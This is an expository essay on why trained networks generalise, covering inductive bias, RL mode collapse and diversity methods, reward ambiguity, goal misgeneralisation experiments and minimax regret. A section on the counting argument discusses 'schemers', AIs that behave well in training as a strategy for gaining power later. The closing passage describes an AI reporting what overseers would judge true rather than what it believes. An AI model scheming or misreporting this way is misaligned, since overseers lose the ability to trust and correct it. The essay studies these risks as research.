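The optimiser may have little to do with why trained networks generalise. If the weight settings that generalise well take up most of the space of settings that fit the training data, almost any search will end at one of them. Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* by finding weights without gradient descent. In their simplest method, they drew weights at random, discarded them if they misclassified any training example and drew again. The networks they kept did about as well on test images as networks trained by gradient descent. Random guessing quickly becomes impractical as the training set grows, so these comparisons used very small training sets and easy two-class tasks.

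In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost*, Mingard and colleagues (2020) estimated how often random weights that fit the training data would produce a given set of test answers, and how often stochastic gradient descent produced the same set. The two frequencies were strongly correlated across several architectures and data sets. For larger networks, they approximated the first frequency because nobody can draw enough random weights to measure it directly.

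In the two-feature example, gradient descent gives exactly the same distribution of solutions as drawing random weights and keeping only those that satisfy w1 + w2 = 1. If the initial weights come from a normal distribution with equal spread, their sum and difference are independent, so both procedures leave the distribution of the difference unchanged. Both therefore give predictions at (1, −1) centred on 0. This agreement is one reason some researchers treat random initial weights as samples from a Bayesian prior. Neither procedure favours the correct prediction of 1, because the rule that produces it does not occupy an especially large volume of weight space.

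The architecture can represent solutions that fit the training data but generalize badly. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, describe an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded a network for doing badly on a set of held-out examples while it fitted the training data. The resulting networks had near-perfect training accuracy but got less than 53% of test cases right, where guessing would get 50%. Networks trained normally got 98.5% right. Many of the bad networks had weights close to those that ordinary training found, which is consistent with the volume account because rare solutions can still be nearby.

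### What all runs share and what the seed changes

Runs that differ only in the seed share the same data, architecture, optimiser and method of drawing initial weights, so any bias from these sources pushes them all the same way. Shah and colleagues' networks relied on the digit because of such a bias, and the unbalanced bird example shows how one can lead every run to the same confident error. If ten runs agree on an unfamiliar input, the agreement may come from a shared bias, so it is weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent predictions would be.

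The seed determines which solution training reaches among those the shared bias leaves open. In the two-feature example, the seed matters only through the initial weights, because every training example pushes the weights along the same line. In a deep network, the order of the examples can matter too, because the push from each example depends on the current weights. A different order produces different intermediate weights and can send training along a different path.

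Apicella and colleagues varied the initial weights, the data order and the dropout pattern one at a time, training 100 networks for each. On a table of acoustic measurements of spoken letters, changing only the initial weights gave test accuracies with a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points, at a batch size of 64. Changing only the data order gave 1.1 points, and changing only the dropout pattern gave 0.8. Varying all three together gave 1.6, close to the result for initial weights alone. On their tabular data sets, networks also generally disagreed most on individual cases when their initial weights differed, even when their accuracies were nearly equal.

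The pattern was much weaker for the photographs in CIFAR-10, where the corresponding standard deviations were all between 0.3 and 0.4 points. The tabular experiments used small fully connected networks and the image experiments used a convolutional one, so Apicella and colleagues cannot tell whether the data or the architecture caused the difference. These figures measure variation in overall accuracy, not agreement on individual photographs.

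Training runs with the same seed may still end differently, because computers round the results of arithmetic and the rounding depends on the order of operations. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors split long sums into parts and may combine them in a different order each time. Two runs can then differ in their last digits after one step, and later steps can enlarge the difference. Apicella and colleagues did not measure this effect, but they advise developers to record the hardware and software settings along with a separate seed for each source of randomness.

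### The counting argument

In his report *Scheming AIs* (2023), the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith describes an argument that training will probably return a bad solution if bad solutions far outnumber good ones. He uses "schemer" to mean an AI that behaves well in training as a strategy for gaining power later. According to the argument, a schemer could earn a high reward with almost any long-term goal, while a system that isn't scheming would need fairly specific goals. There are therefore "more" schemers, and other things equal, training should produce one.

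Belrose and Pope parody the counting argument by applying it to a network that learns four-digit addition from 992 problems. With 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, about 10^430,096,561 functions get all 992 right. The share of those that get even half of the remaining problems right is too small for standard mathematical software to compute. By this reasoning, a trained network should fail at addition, and a larger network should do worse because it can represent more of the bad functions. In practice, networks learn to add, and larger ones usually generalise at least as well as smaller ones.

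The principle of indifference assigns each possibility equal probability when nothing favours one over another, but the result depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point on a random radius and draws the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random within the circle. A "random" chord has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to draw it, and the same holds for a "random" network.

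The parody defeats any argument that gives every function equal probability, but a defender can count weight settings or programs instead of functions. Several readers commenting on Belrose and Pope's essay follow the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger in objecting that many more of these implement a simple function, because a simple function leaves more of the specification free.

Suppose a computer file has 100 bits. A general rule for addition takes 20 of them and the other 80 can be anything, so 2^80 files implement it. A lookup table takes 60 bits for the training answers and 30 for arbitrary answers elsewhere, leaving 10 free. There are 2^30 such tables, about a billion, with 2^10 files each. That makes 2^40 files for all the tables combined, about a trillion times fewer than for the rule. Counting files rather than distinct rules and tables, the argument correctly predicts that networks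 learn to add. It can still predict schemers if the descriptions of scheming systems leave more bits free than those of honest ones.

Another reader asks why counting matters once simplicity sets the weights, since the number of alternatives hardly matters if one of them is much more likely than the rest. Belrose and Pope object similarly to simplicity arguments for scheming, since nobody has shown that the relevant kind of simplicity is the kind that governs neural networks. They put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. That figure needs more support than their parody provides, because refuting an argument for scheming doesn't make scheming improbable. Carlsmith told them that he finds a looser version of the counting argument more compelling. In that version, the many ways of ending up with a schemer only justify giving the possibility substantial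 weight until someone explains why training would avoid it.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* takes a position between these, treating a count as some evidence, but weaker evidence the further it is from how developers actually train a system. In the comments, a critic replies that friendly goals would be a tiny share of almost any sensible space of possibilities. The post's author answers with an analogy from biology. Only a tiny fraction of the possible DNA that could build an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produced legs easily. This is a fair reply to an argument from counting alone, but the author concedes that nobody knows how hard it is to design a training process that selects for harmlessness as reliably as evolution selected for legs.

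For the counting argument to work, its supporters need to name a distribution that resembles real training, such as random initial weights followed by gradient descent on a particular data set, and show that bad solutions have a high probability under that distribution once the network fits the data. Counting the bad functions does not show this, and neither does building a bad network on purpose.

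Critics need evidence from cases where the good and bad solutions behave differently. Success at addition shows that training avoids functions that fail on ordinary held-out problems. But the shape rule and the background rule both pass every held-out test from the original source, and a schemer that behaves well throughout training would pass too. Belrose and Pope cite work by John Miller and colleagues, in which performance on familiar data was an excellent predictor of performance on test sets that look fairly different. That evidence is relevant, but even when the correlation across many models is strong, two equally accurate models can give opposite answers on particular inputs. The most direct test is to train many networks that differ only in the seed and compare them on inputs where the rules they might have learned give different answers.

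## How reward maximisation treats equally rewarded answers

With maximum likelihood, a network does best when its probabilities match how often each answer appears in the data. If a question asks for a prime number between 10 and 20, and the answers 11, 13, 17 and 19 appear equally often in the training text, the network should give each a probability of 25%.

Reinforcement learning removes this constraint. If a policy gives answer y with probability p(y) and the answer earns reward r(y), training tries to maximise the expected reward,

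J = Σ p(y)·r(y).

If each of the four primes earns 1 and everything else earns 0, J is the total probability of a correct answer. A policy that always answers 11 has J = 1, and so does one that gives all four primes equally often. In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) prove more generally that every policy that gives only correct answers maximises J. They study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program marks each answer right or wrong. Developers use this method to train language models in mathematics and coding.

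The tie depends on the rewards being exactly equal. If 11 earned 1 and the other primes earned 0.99, only a policy that always answered 11 would maximise J. Mixing answers never gives a higher expected reward than always giving the best of them, but it can give a higher log-likelihood.

### Why training narrows

J doesn't distinguish among correct answers, so how the probability is divided among them depends on the training process. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm, the policy generates a group of K answers to the same prompt. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative advantage.

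Suppose a problem has two correct solutions, which the policy currently gives 30% and 20% of the time. A group of eight answers will contain an average of 2.4 copies of the first and 1.6 of the second. Each copy has the same advantage, so the first solution gets one and a half times as much reinforcement. Its probability rises faster, and it makes up a larger share of the next group. Once a solution's probability has fallen to 1%, a group of eight has only an 8% chance of including it. When a group doesn't include it, it gets no reinforcement and loses probability to correct solutions that do.

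Lochab and colleagues call this last stage irreversible, which is a little too strong, because a rare solution is still reinforced at full strength whenever the policy produces it. They checked the process in a small simulation with three correct outputs. The output that started with the highest probability ended up with almost all of it. When every output started with the same probability, one of them still took over, and which one it was depended on chance. The random seed can therefore determine which correct answer survives, even though all of them earn the same reward.

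### Is collapse inevitable?

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the speed of this process for an idealised policy that has one adjustable score per answer. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, so the log of the ratio of two probabilities equals the difference between their scores. Exact gradient ascent on J raises the score of answer i at the rate p_i·a_i, where the advantage a_i is its reward minus J. The log-ratio of answers i and j therefore changes at the rate

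p_i·a_i − p_j·a_j.

Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, and a wrong answer has 0.5. The expected reward J is 0.5, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.5. The log-ratio of the first correct answer's probability to the second's grows at 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05 per unit of training time.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that the ratio grows exponentially and that collapse onto one answer is inevitable, even with equal rewards. But when all correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones earn 0, the advantage of a correct answer equals the share of wrong answers. As the policy becomes more accurate, that share shrinks and the drift slows down. Following the example forward with the same equation gives these values:

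| Accuracy | Training time | Growth rate of the log-ratio | First answer's share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.05 | 60% |
| 90% | 9 | 0.035 | 69% |
| 99% | 66 | 0.0065 | 83% |
| 99.9% | 560 | 0.0009 | 93% |

The first answer eventually takes over, but the ratio of its probability to the other's ends up growing only roughly with the square root of training time. Collapse is inevitable only if training never stops, and two answers that start with exactly equal probabilities stay equal. Unequal rewards don't produce lasting exponential growth either, because the winning answer's advantage shrinks as the average reward approaches that answer's reward.

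GRPO slows down less than this idealised version because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards. At 99% accuracy, this makes a correct answer's advantage about 0.1 instead of 0.01. When every answer in a group is correct, though, all the advantages are zero and the group has no effect.

The idealised equation also leaves out sampling noise, which can narrow a policy even when training favours no answer on average. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) analyse a simpler algorithm that gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and doesn't subtract the average reward. At 100% accuracy, the expected change in every score is zero, but each step reinforces whichever answers the policy happened to produce, so the probabilities wander. Wang and colleagues prove that the expected distance from an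 even spread never falls. In genetic drift, chance alone can similarly eliminate a variant from a small population even if it is no worse than the others.

They also trained a small transformer to find routes through a network of 100 points. After it reached 100% accuracy on the training routes, the number of different correct routes it produced in 100 attempts kept falling, until it gave only one for each pair of endpoints. Its accuracy on new pairs declined as its routes became less varied.

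### What the KL penalty preserves

Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The objective becomes J − β·KL(π‖π_ref), where π is the trained policy, π_ref is the reference, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the trained policy's own answers. The policy that maximises this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

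π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β).

The ratio between two answers is therefore their ratio in the reference policy, multiplied by exp((r₁ − r₂)/β).

If the rewards are equal, that factor is 1. In the example with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, at β = 0.02 the wrong answer's probability falls almost to zero, and the two correct answers end up with 60% and 40%. The penalty also preserves the reference policy's imbalances, so a correct answer that was a hundred times rarer than another stays a hundred times rarer.

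A small difference in reward has a large effect when β is small. At β = 0.02, a gap of 0.1 multiplies the ratio by e⁵, or about 148. The second answer is the less common of the two, but if it earned 0.1 more than the first, it would outnumber the first by 99 to 1. At β = 0.1, the same gap would multiply the ratio by only 2.7.

This formula reconciles two seemingly conflicting claims about whether a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) train one model to insert errors into mathematical reasoning and another to catch them. They add a KL penalty and a bonus for randomness to both, partly to avoid mode collapse. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, however, titled their paper *KL-regularized reinforcement learning is designed to mode collapse*. The penalty prevents collapse among equally rewarded answers, as long as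 the reference policy already gives them in reasonable proportions. When rewards differ by much more than β, the optimal policy itself is concentrated. A program that marks answers right or wrong produces many exact ties, but a learned reward model that scores essays will seldom give two good ones exactly the same score.

*All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) groups answers into strategies, which are sets of answers that training tends to reinforce or suppress together. Its theorem shows that if the gap between the best two strategies is large enough relative to β, the optimum puts nearly all its probability on the best one.

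How much this matters for right-or-wrong rewards depends on what the policy can control. Suppose one strategy succeeds 95% of the time and another 85%. If the policy can choose a strategy but cannot tell which attempts will succeed, the expected rewards differ by 0.1, and at β = 0.02 the ratio of the strategies' probabilities changes by a factor of 148. If it can learn to produce only the successful attempts within each strategy, every attempt earns 1, and the ratio changes by a factor of only 0.95/0.85, or 1.12. Real models presumably fall in between. In Huang and colleagues' experiments on two model families, accuracy eventually dropped abruptly under GRPO even with a KL penalty.

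Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, attribute collapse onto a single answer to the direction of the KL penalty. The usual form, reverse KL, averages over the trained policy's answers, while forward KL averages over the reference policy's answers and so heavily penalises dropping any of them. They write that reverse KL theoretically forces the policy towards a single high-probability solution. But the formula above is the exact optimum under reverse KL, and it keeps every tied answer that the reference policy gives. If a policy trained with reverse KL collapses onto one of several tied answers, the cause must be something else, such as a network that can't represent the optimum or a training run that doesn't reach it. Forward KL still has a practical advantage, because its training examples come from the reference policy and can include answers that the current policy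 has stopped producing.

### Does narrowing reduce what a model can solve?

Researchers usually measure the effect with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Suppose a model solves problem A in 50% of attempts and problem B in 5%. Its pass@1 is 27.5%, and its pass@64 is about 98%. If training raises A to 100% and lowers B to 0%, pass@1 rises to 50% and pass@64 falls to 50%.

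*The Choice of Divergence* reports this pattern in language models trained on mathematics and database queries. Both with reverse KL and with no KL penalty, training improved pass@1 but lowered pass@k well below the original model's. The trained models solved only about 85% of the problems they could solve before. Reverse KL did worse than no penalty on tasks unlike the training data.

J does not distinguish between equally rewarded answers, but that alone does not explain these losses. A policy that always gives the same correct answer to a problem has a pass@k of 100% on it, as does one that gives twenty different correct answers. Pass@k falls only if the model stops solving some problems altogether. Narrowing could cause this if the model comes to use one method more than others and that method fails on other problems, as seems to have happened to Wang and colleagues' route-finder late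 in training. Ordinary forgetting could also cause it, because the model uses the same weights for every problem.

Reinforcement learning can also widen the range of problems a model can solve. Wang and colleagues prove that in their setting, each training step is equivalent to supervised training on the policy's own correct answers, which can include routes missing from the original data. On new pairs of endpoints, reinforcement learning at first improved test accuracy, while further supervised training on the original routes made it worse. A similar gain in a language model would show up in pass@k, the chance of solving a problem within k attempts. If training raised the success rate on a hard problem from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10, pass@64 would rise from 0.6% to 99.9%.

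Whether reinforcement learning expands or shrinks a model's range of solutions depends on whether the model gains more solutions than it loses. *The Choice of Divergence* reports a net loss for several common training methods on models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, but its results don't establish that every reinforcement learning run has this effect.

### Training towards a chosen spread

Several methods replace the indifference of J with a specific target distribution. The targets differ more than their shared aim of diversity suggests. Take three answers A, B and C with reference probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 and rewards of 1, 1 and 0.9:

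| Training target | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected reward | any split with B | any split with A | 0 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Proportional to reward | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Uniform over correct answers, with C marked wrong | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, are trained to sample answers with probability proportional to reward, and some researchers also use them to sample competing explanations of data. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) compared a GFlowNet with GRPO on a navigation task with four equally rewarded regions. GRPO ended up going to the same region every time, while the GFlowNet went to all four, with shares between 19% and 32%. The paper's own method, which divides an answer's reward by a measure of how many similar answers are in the group, split more evenly, with shares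 between 24% and 26%. GRPO had the highest average reward, 6.96, because it stayed close to the peak of that region. The paper's method averaged 4.59, and the GFlowNet, which samples some lower-reward answers by design, averaged 3.44.

A policy that samples answers in proportion to reward gives the best answer less often as the number of low-reward answers grows. If one answer earns 1 and a thousand others earn 0.01 each, the policy gives the best answer only 9% of the time.

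Sinha and colleagues reach the same target by dividing each answer's reward by its current probability. In the example with two correct answers at 0.3 and 0.2, this makes the log-ratio change at −0.2 instead of +0.05, so the rarer answer becomes as common as the other. The probabilities cancel in the expected value of the scaled reward, which makes it the same for every policy. The method therefore works only because it treats the divisor as fixed when it calculates each update.

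They tested it on HypoSpace, a benchmark in which a language model must find as many valid solutions as possible to problems whose valid solutions are known and finite in number. They compared the method with GRPO and with FlowRL, which adapts ideas from GFlowNets to language models. The table gives the share of valid solutions that each method found.

| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | Inverse probability scaling |
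|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16% | 13% | 44% |
| Three-dimensional structures | 32% | 27% | 90% |
| Boolean programs | 10% | 11% | 61% |

These are large gains, but the method needs enough samples to estimate how common each answer is. With groups of four samples, it found only 18% of the causal graphs, barely more than GRPO. It also needs a way to tell when two answers are the same, which is easier for graphs than for essays. The developers of a competing method ran the comparison in which FlowRL did poorly, so the result is weak evidence of how well FlowRL can perform when carefully tuned.

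*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that FlowRL can still collapse because it minimises the reverse KL divergence to its target. An unrestricted policy would match the target exactly at the minimum of either the forward or the reverse KL divergence, so the objection concerns how the policy behaves during training. The paper's alternative method compares the policy's relative preferences within each group of answers with a target based on the rewards. On a set of hard optimisation problems, this method raised solution quality from 40.1% to 43.9% of a near-optimal baseline, and it improved mathematical reasoning by 2%.

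Uniform-correct optimisation, the method that Lochab and colleagues propose, adds a penalty when the policy's distribution over correct answers is uneven. In practice, it shifts some of GRPO's reinforcement from common correct answers to rare ones. With one copy each of the answers at 0.3 and 0.2 and a penalty strength of 0.5, the rarer answer gets 55% of the reinforcement. The method produced these averages over five mathematics benchmarks:

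| Model | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, uniform-correct | Pass@64, GRPO | Pass@64, uniform-correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8% | 39.7% | 74.8% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4% | 47.6% | 79.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1% | 33.9% | 68.4% | 73.2% |

Pass@64 rose by 3.5 to 4.8 points, but the smallest model lost 2 points of pass@1. The distilled 7B model's largest gain over GRPO on a single benchmark was 10 points on AIME24, a 30-problem mathematics competition, which means it solved three more problems. A simpler method that gives extra credit for randomness came within 0.2 points of uniform-correct optimisation on that model's average pass@64. The benefit of aiming for a uniform distribution is therefore less certain than the benefit of preserving variety in some way.

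Most of these methods adjust only the answers in the current group, so they can strengthen a rare solution only if the policy produces it.

### Varied answers and uncertainty

A policy that gives all four primes equally often shows no uncertainty about the question, since all four answers are right. Varied answers can express uncertainty when they are possible explanations, such as HypoSpace's causal graphs, but only if the probability of each answer reflects how well the evidence supports it. Probabilities proportional to reward do this only if the reward is designed to reflect that support.

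A policy can also vary its answers without representing uncertainty about which policy is right. Suppose a model has learned to identify birds and cars by their backgrounds, and a developer has trained it to vary its wording. Shown a bird in the street, the model might call the bird a car in twenty different ways. More samples from this model would not reveal that another policy with the same training reward would have recognised the bird. Uniform-correct optimisation has a unique optimum for each training prompt, but that optimum does not determine what the policy does on a prompt unlike any in training.

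## Policies that earn the same reward but pursue different goals

A policy's behavior in situations that never arise in training does not affect its training reward. For an agent that takes many steps, the expected reward J is the sum of the rewards of all complete runs through the environment, each multiplied by the probability that the policy produces that run. If the policy has zero probability of reaching a state, it can take any action there without changing J.

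Suppose an agent starts at square 5 of a ten-square corridor and earns 10 for reaching a coin, which is always at square 10 during training. The policies "move right" and "move towards the coin" both take five steps and earn 10. If someone later puts the coin at square 1, the first policy moves the agent away from it. The agent probably wandered into squares 1 to 4 early in training, but once it heads straight for the coin, it stops visiting them and the reward no longer corrects its behaviour there. That behaviour can still change, because the network uses the same weights for every square.

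### Many rewards for one behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from an expert's behaviour and tries to infer the reward the expert is maximising. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called the main difficulty "degeneracy", meaning that a large set of reward functions would make the observed behaviour optimal. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour optimal.

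*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an assistant that learns to book flights from a traveller's past choices. The traveller, Alice, dislikes high fares, stops and night flights, but the assistant learns a reward function that favours expensive night flights. In the table, Alice chose the first flight over the next two. The last two rows are the options in a new choice.

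| Flight | Alice's reward: −cost − 5·stops − 3·night | Learned reward: cost − 5·stops + 2·night |
|---|---|---|
| Cost 7, non-stop, night (chosen) | −10 | 9 |
| Cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| Cost 4, non-stop, day (new) | −4 | 4 |
| Cost 9, non-stop, night (new) | −12 | 11 |

Both functions explain Alice's choice, because she took the only non-stop flight. When both flights are non-stop, the assistant books the one she would like less.

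Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each state, with zero for states that end the run, and let γ be the discount factor, which multiplies the value of a reward for each step of delay. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′ leaves the optimal policies unchanged in any environment. Over a whole run, the discounted additions sum to −Φ at the starting state, which no policy can affect. The original and modified rewards therefore have the same optimal policies, much as reordered copies of a network compute the same function.

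Other differences matter only when the environment changes. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which reward functions remain possible after unlimited data of various kinds. If the data are an optimal policy's runs, the reward in states it doesn't visit is almost unconstrained. The main restriction is that the reward must not make entering those states attractive. This ambiguity does no harm if the learned reward is used only to find an optimal policy for the same environment.

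A small change in how the environment responds can remove that protection. Suppose a robot's step forward always lands on square A when the floor is dry. Data from dry floors then don't constrain the reward for landing on square B after that step. If the floor is icy and the step lands on B 10% of the time, a reward of 1 for A and 1,000 for B makes the step worth about 101 on average, while −1,000 for B makes it worth about −99. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of data sources, an action's average learned reward can take any value wherever the new environment responds differently to that action. Their proof requires rewards that can depend on where an action leads.

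*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that more varied demonstrations can resolve the ambiguity about an expert's reward when the expert also values some randomness in their actions. The demonstrations must show the expert pursuing the same reward under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments.

Developers using ordinary reinforcement learning know the reward, but the agent's behaviour in training would also be optimal under many other rewards. They therefore can't tell from a perfect training score which reward best predicts what the agent will do elsewhere.

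### Wrong goals, wrong rewards and incompetence

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) defines goal misgeneralisation as a failure in which an agent still acts capably in a new environment but gets a low reward because it appears to pursue a different objective. Shah and colleagues add that the agent must be capable of the intended task in that environment, meaning that a little extra tuning would make it do the task well.

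With a wrong reward, by contrast, the agent scores well by doing something its designers did not want. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that Ibarz and colleagues trained on the video game Montezuma's Revenge with a learned reward function. The agent had to climb a ladder to get a key, but the learned reward was high near the top of the ladder, so the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. More training on that reward would have reinforced the mistake. An agent with a misgeneralised goal scores badly even on the reward it was trained with, so further training in the new situation could correct it.

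Shah and colleagues use a single agent to show the difference between a wrong goal and incompetence. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed between episodes, and in training it often had a partner that knew the order. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. When they replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it and did far worse than a random policy. The agent received its past rewards as an input, so it had enough information to notice the mistake.

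Researchers don't always strictly distinguish goal misgeneralisation from incompetence. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) presents a case of goal misgeneralisation in which the agent "gets stuck" when the goal or some lava moves, which sounds more like incompetence. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that Langosco and colleagues formally define goal-directed behaviour but not what counts as a low reward.

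### The first demonstrations

Langosco and colleagues were the first to demonstrate in deep reinforcement learning that a policy can earn the training reward while pursuing a different goal. In CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels, the agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and went to the end of the level. This happened across several random seeds, so the training procedure's inductive bias must have favoured moving right. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different algorithm and found that making the coin invisible hardly changed the agent's score, so the agent had apparently collected coins only by bumping into them.

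Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the results, and higher percentages helped more. In Shah and colleagues' version, an agent that had seen coins only in the last 20% of each level learned to find them anywhere.

Varying the goal's position was less effective in a maze where the agent looked for cheese. Langosco and colleagues first kept the cheese in the upper right corner, then varied its position within larger and larger regions around that corner. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer reliably led it to the cheese.

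In another game, keys and chests, the agent earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. It sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to value keys more easily because it came across them more often than it received a reward.

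They also found that two parts of the same CoinRun agent had learned different proxies. The agent was trained with an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts future reward and guides the actor's training. In 950 images from the game, the critic predicted more reward near the end of a level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, the critic's prediction was highest just before the wall, but the actor went straight through it in all 114 runs that reached it. The critic had learned to value the wall while the actor had learned to move right, so correcting the critic might not correct the agent.

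Shah and colleagues used a 14 × 14 grid to show that an agent's own success can cause a distribution shift. The grid began with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gained 1 point for each apple it collected. It lost 1 point when it collided with a monster, unless it had a shield, in which case the collision destroyed both the monster and the shield. The best strategy was therefore to collect shields while there were monsters, and apples once the monsters were gone.

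They trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on episodes of 200. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so the agent trained on 25 steps seldom saw a grid without them. In the 200-step test, it destroyed the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so it collected fewer apples than the agent trained on 200 steps. It still collected some apples, so its behaviour fell between the intended goal and a constant preference for shields. The agent trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200.

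The agent with 25-step episodes had received points for apples and never for shields, so its training data contained the information needed to tell the two goals apart. But an agent that overvalued shields could still score well. As Shah and colleagues acknowledge, many of their examples were built to produce goal misgeneralisation, so they provide little evidence of how often it happens in practice.

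### Rare levels and worst-case regret

A few informative levels are not always enough, despite the success of 2% random coins. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Suppose the best possible reward in each level is 1, and the cheese is in the corner of the maze in 99% of training levels. A policy that always goes to the corner earns at least 0.99 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the maximum may stop at this policy. In deployment, the same policy could earn nothing if the cheese is never in the corner.

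They call a level distinguishing if a policy that is optimal for the proxy can do badly on the true goal there. Their first theorem generalises the cheese example. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, if the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the reward shortfall allowed in training, some near-optimal policy will follow the proxy in deployment. The theorem doesn't establish how likely training is to find that policy, which again depends on inductive bias.

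Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead propose minimising worst-case regret. A policy's regret in a level is the best reward any policy could earn there minus the reward this policy earns. In a level with the cheese away from the corner, the corner policy can have a regret of 1, however rare such levels are in training. A policy that behaves optimally in every level has zero regret everywhere, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. If training brings worst-case regret down to 0.01, the policy loses at most 0.01 in any level, and so at most 0.01 on average over any mixture of levels. This result assumes that the policy can observe which level it is in, though Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove a weaker version for partial information.

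Maximising the worst-case reward would not give the same protection as minimising the worst-case regret. If walls block the way to the cheese in one level, every policy earns 0 there, so good and bad policies have the same worst-case reward of 0. Regret in that level is also 0, so the worst-case regret depends on levels where the agent could have done better.

The test used three gridworlds. In the first, the cheese was usually in a corner. In the second, it was usually on a dish, so the agent could learn to seek the dish. The third was a version of keys and chests, with 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in distinguishing levels. The share of distinguishing levels ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with runs at 0% and 100% for comparison.

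Ordinary training on random levels needed about 10% distinguishing levels to avoid goal misgeneralisation in the corner and keys-and-chests tasks, but only about 1% in the dish task. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

The regret-based methods stored levels where the agent seemed to have high regret and trained on those more often. One method reused levels from random sampling, and a more advanced one, ACCEL, also made edited copies. In the corner task, all of them worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some worked with fewer. When the researchers calculated regret exactly, by solving each maze with a separate algorithm, ACCEL worked in all three tasks at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels they tested.

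The practical versions fell short of the theorem. A method that only reuses sampled levels cannot find distinguishing levels if sampling never produces them, and it struggles when they are very rare. The edits in the main experiments didn't turn ordinary levels into distinguishing ones. When edits could do this, ACCEL succeeded even when none of the original levels were distinguishing.

Without the maze-solving algorithm, the methods estimated regret by comparing the agent's current average reward in a level with the best reward it had ever earned there. An agent seldom earns a high reward by chance in a level with few chests, so this estimate can seriously understate how much better the agent could do. In keys and chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training.

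Minimax regret also requires someone to know the right reward in the distinguishing cases. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study a situation where developers may lack that knowledge. Suppose an AI answers questions about the weather, and its developers can check its answers about temperature, rain and wind but cannot observe sunshine directly. The AI could learn a policy of reporting what it believes, or one of reporting whatever the developers would judge to be true. Both policies earn full reward as long as the developers judge correctly in training, but they give different answers to questions the developers would judge incorrectly.

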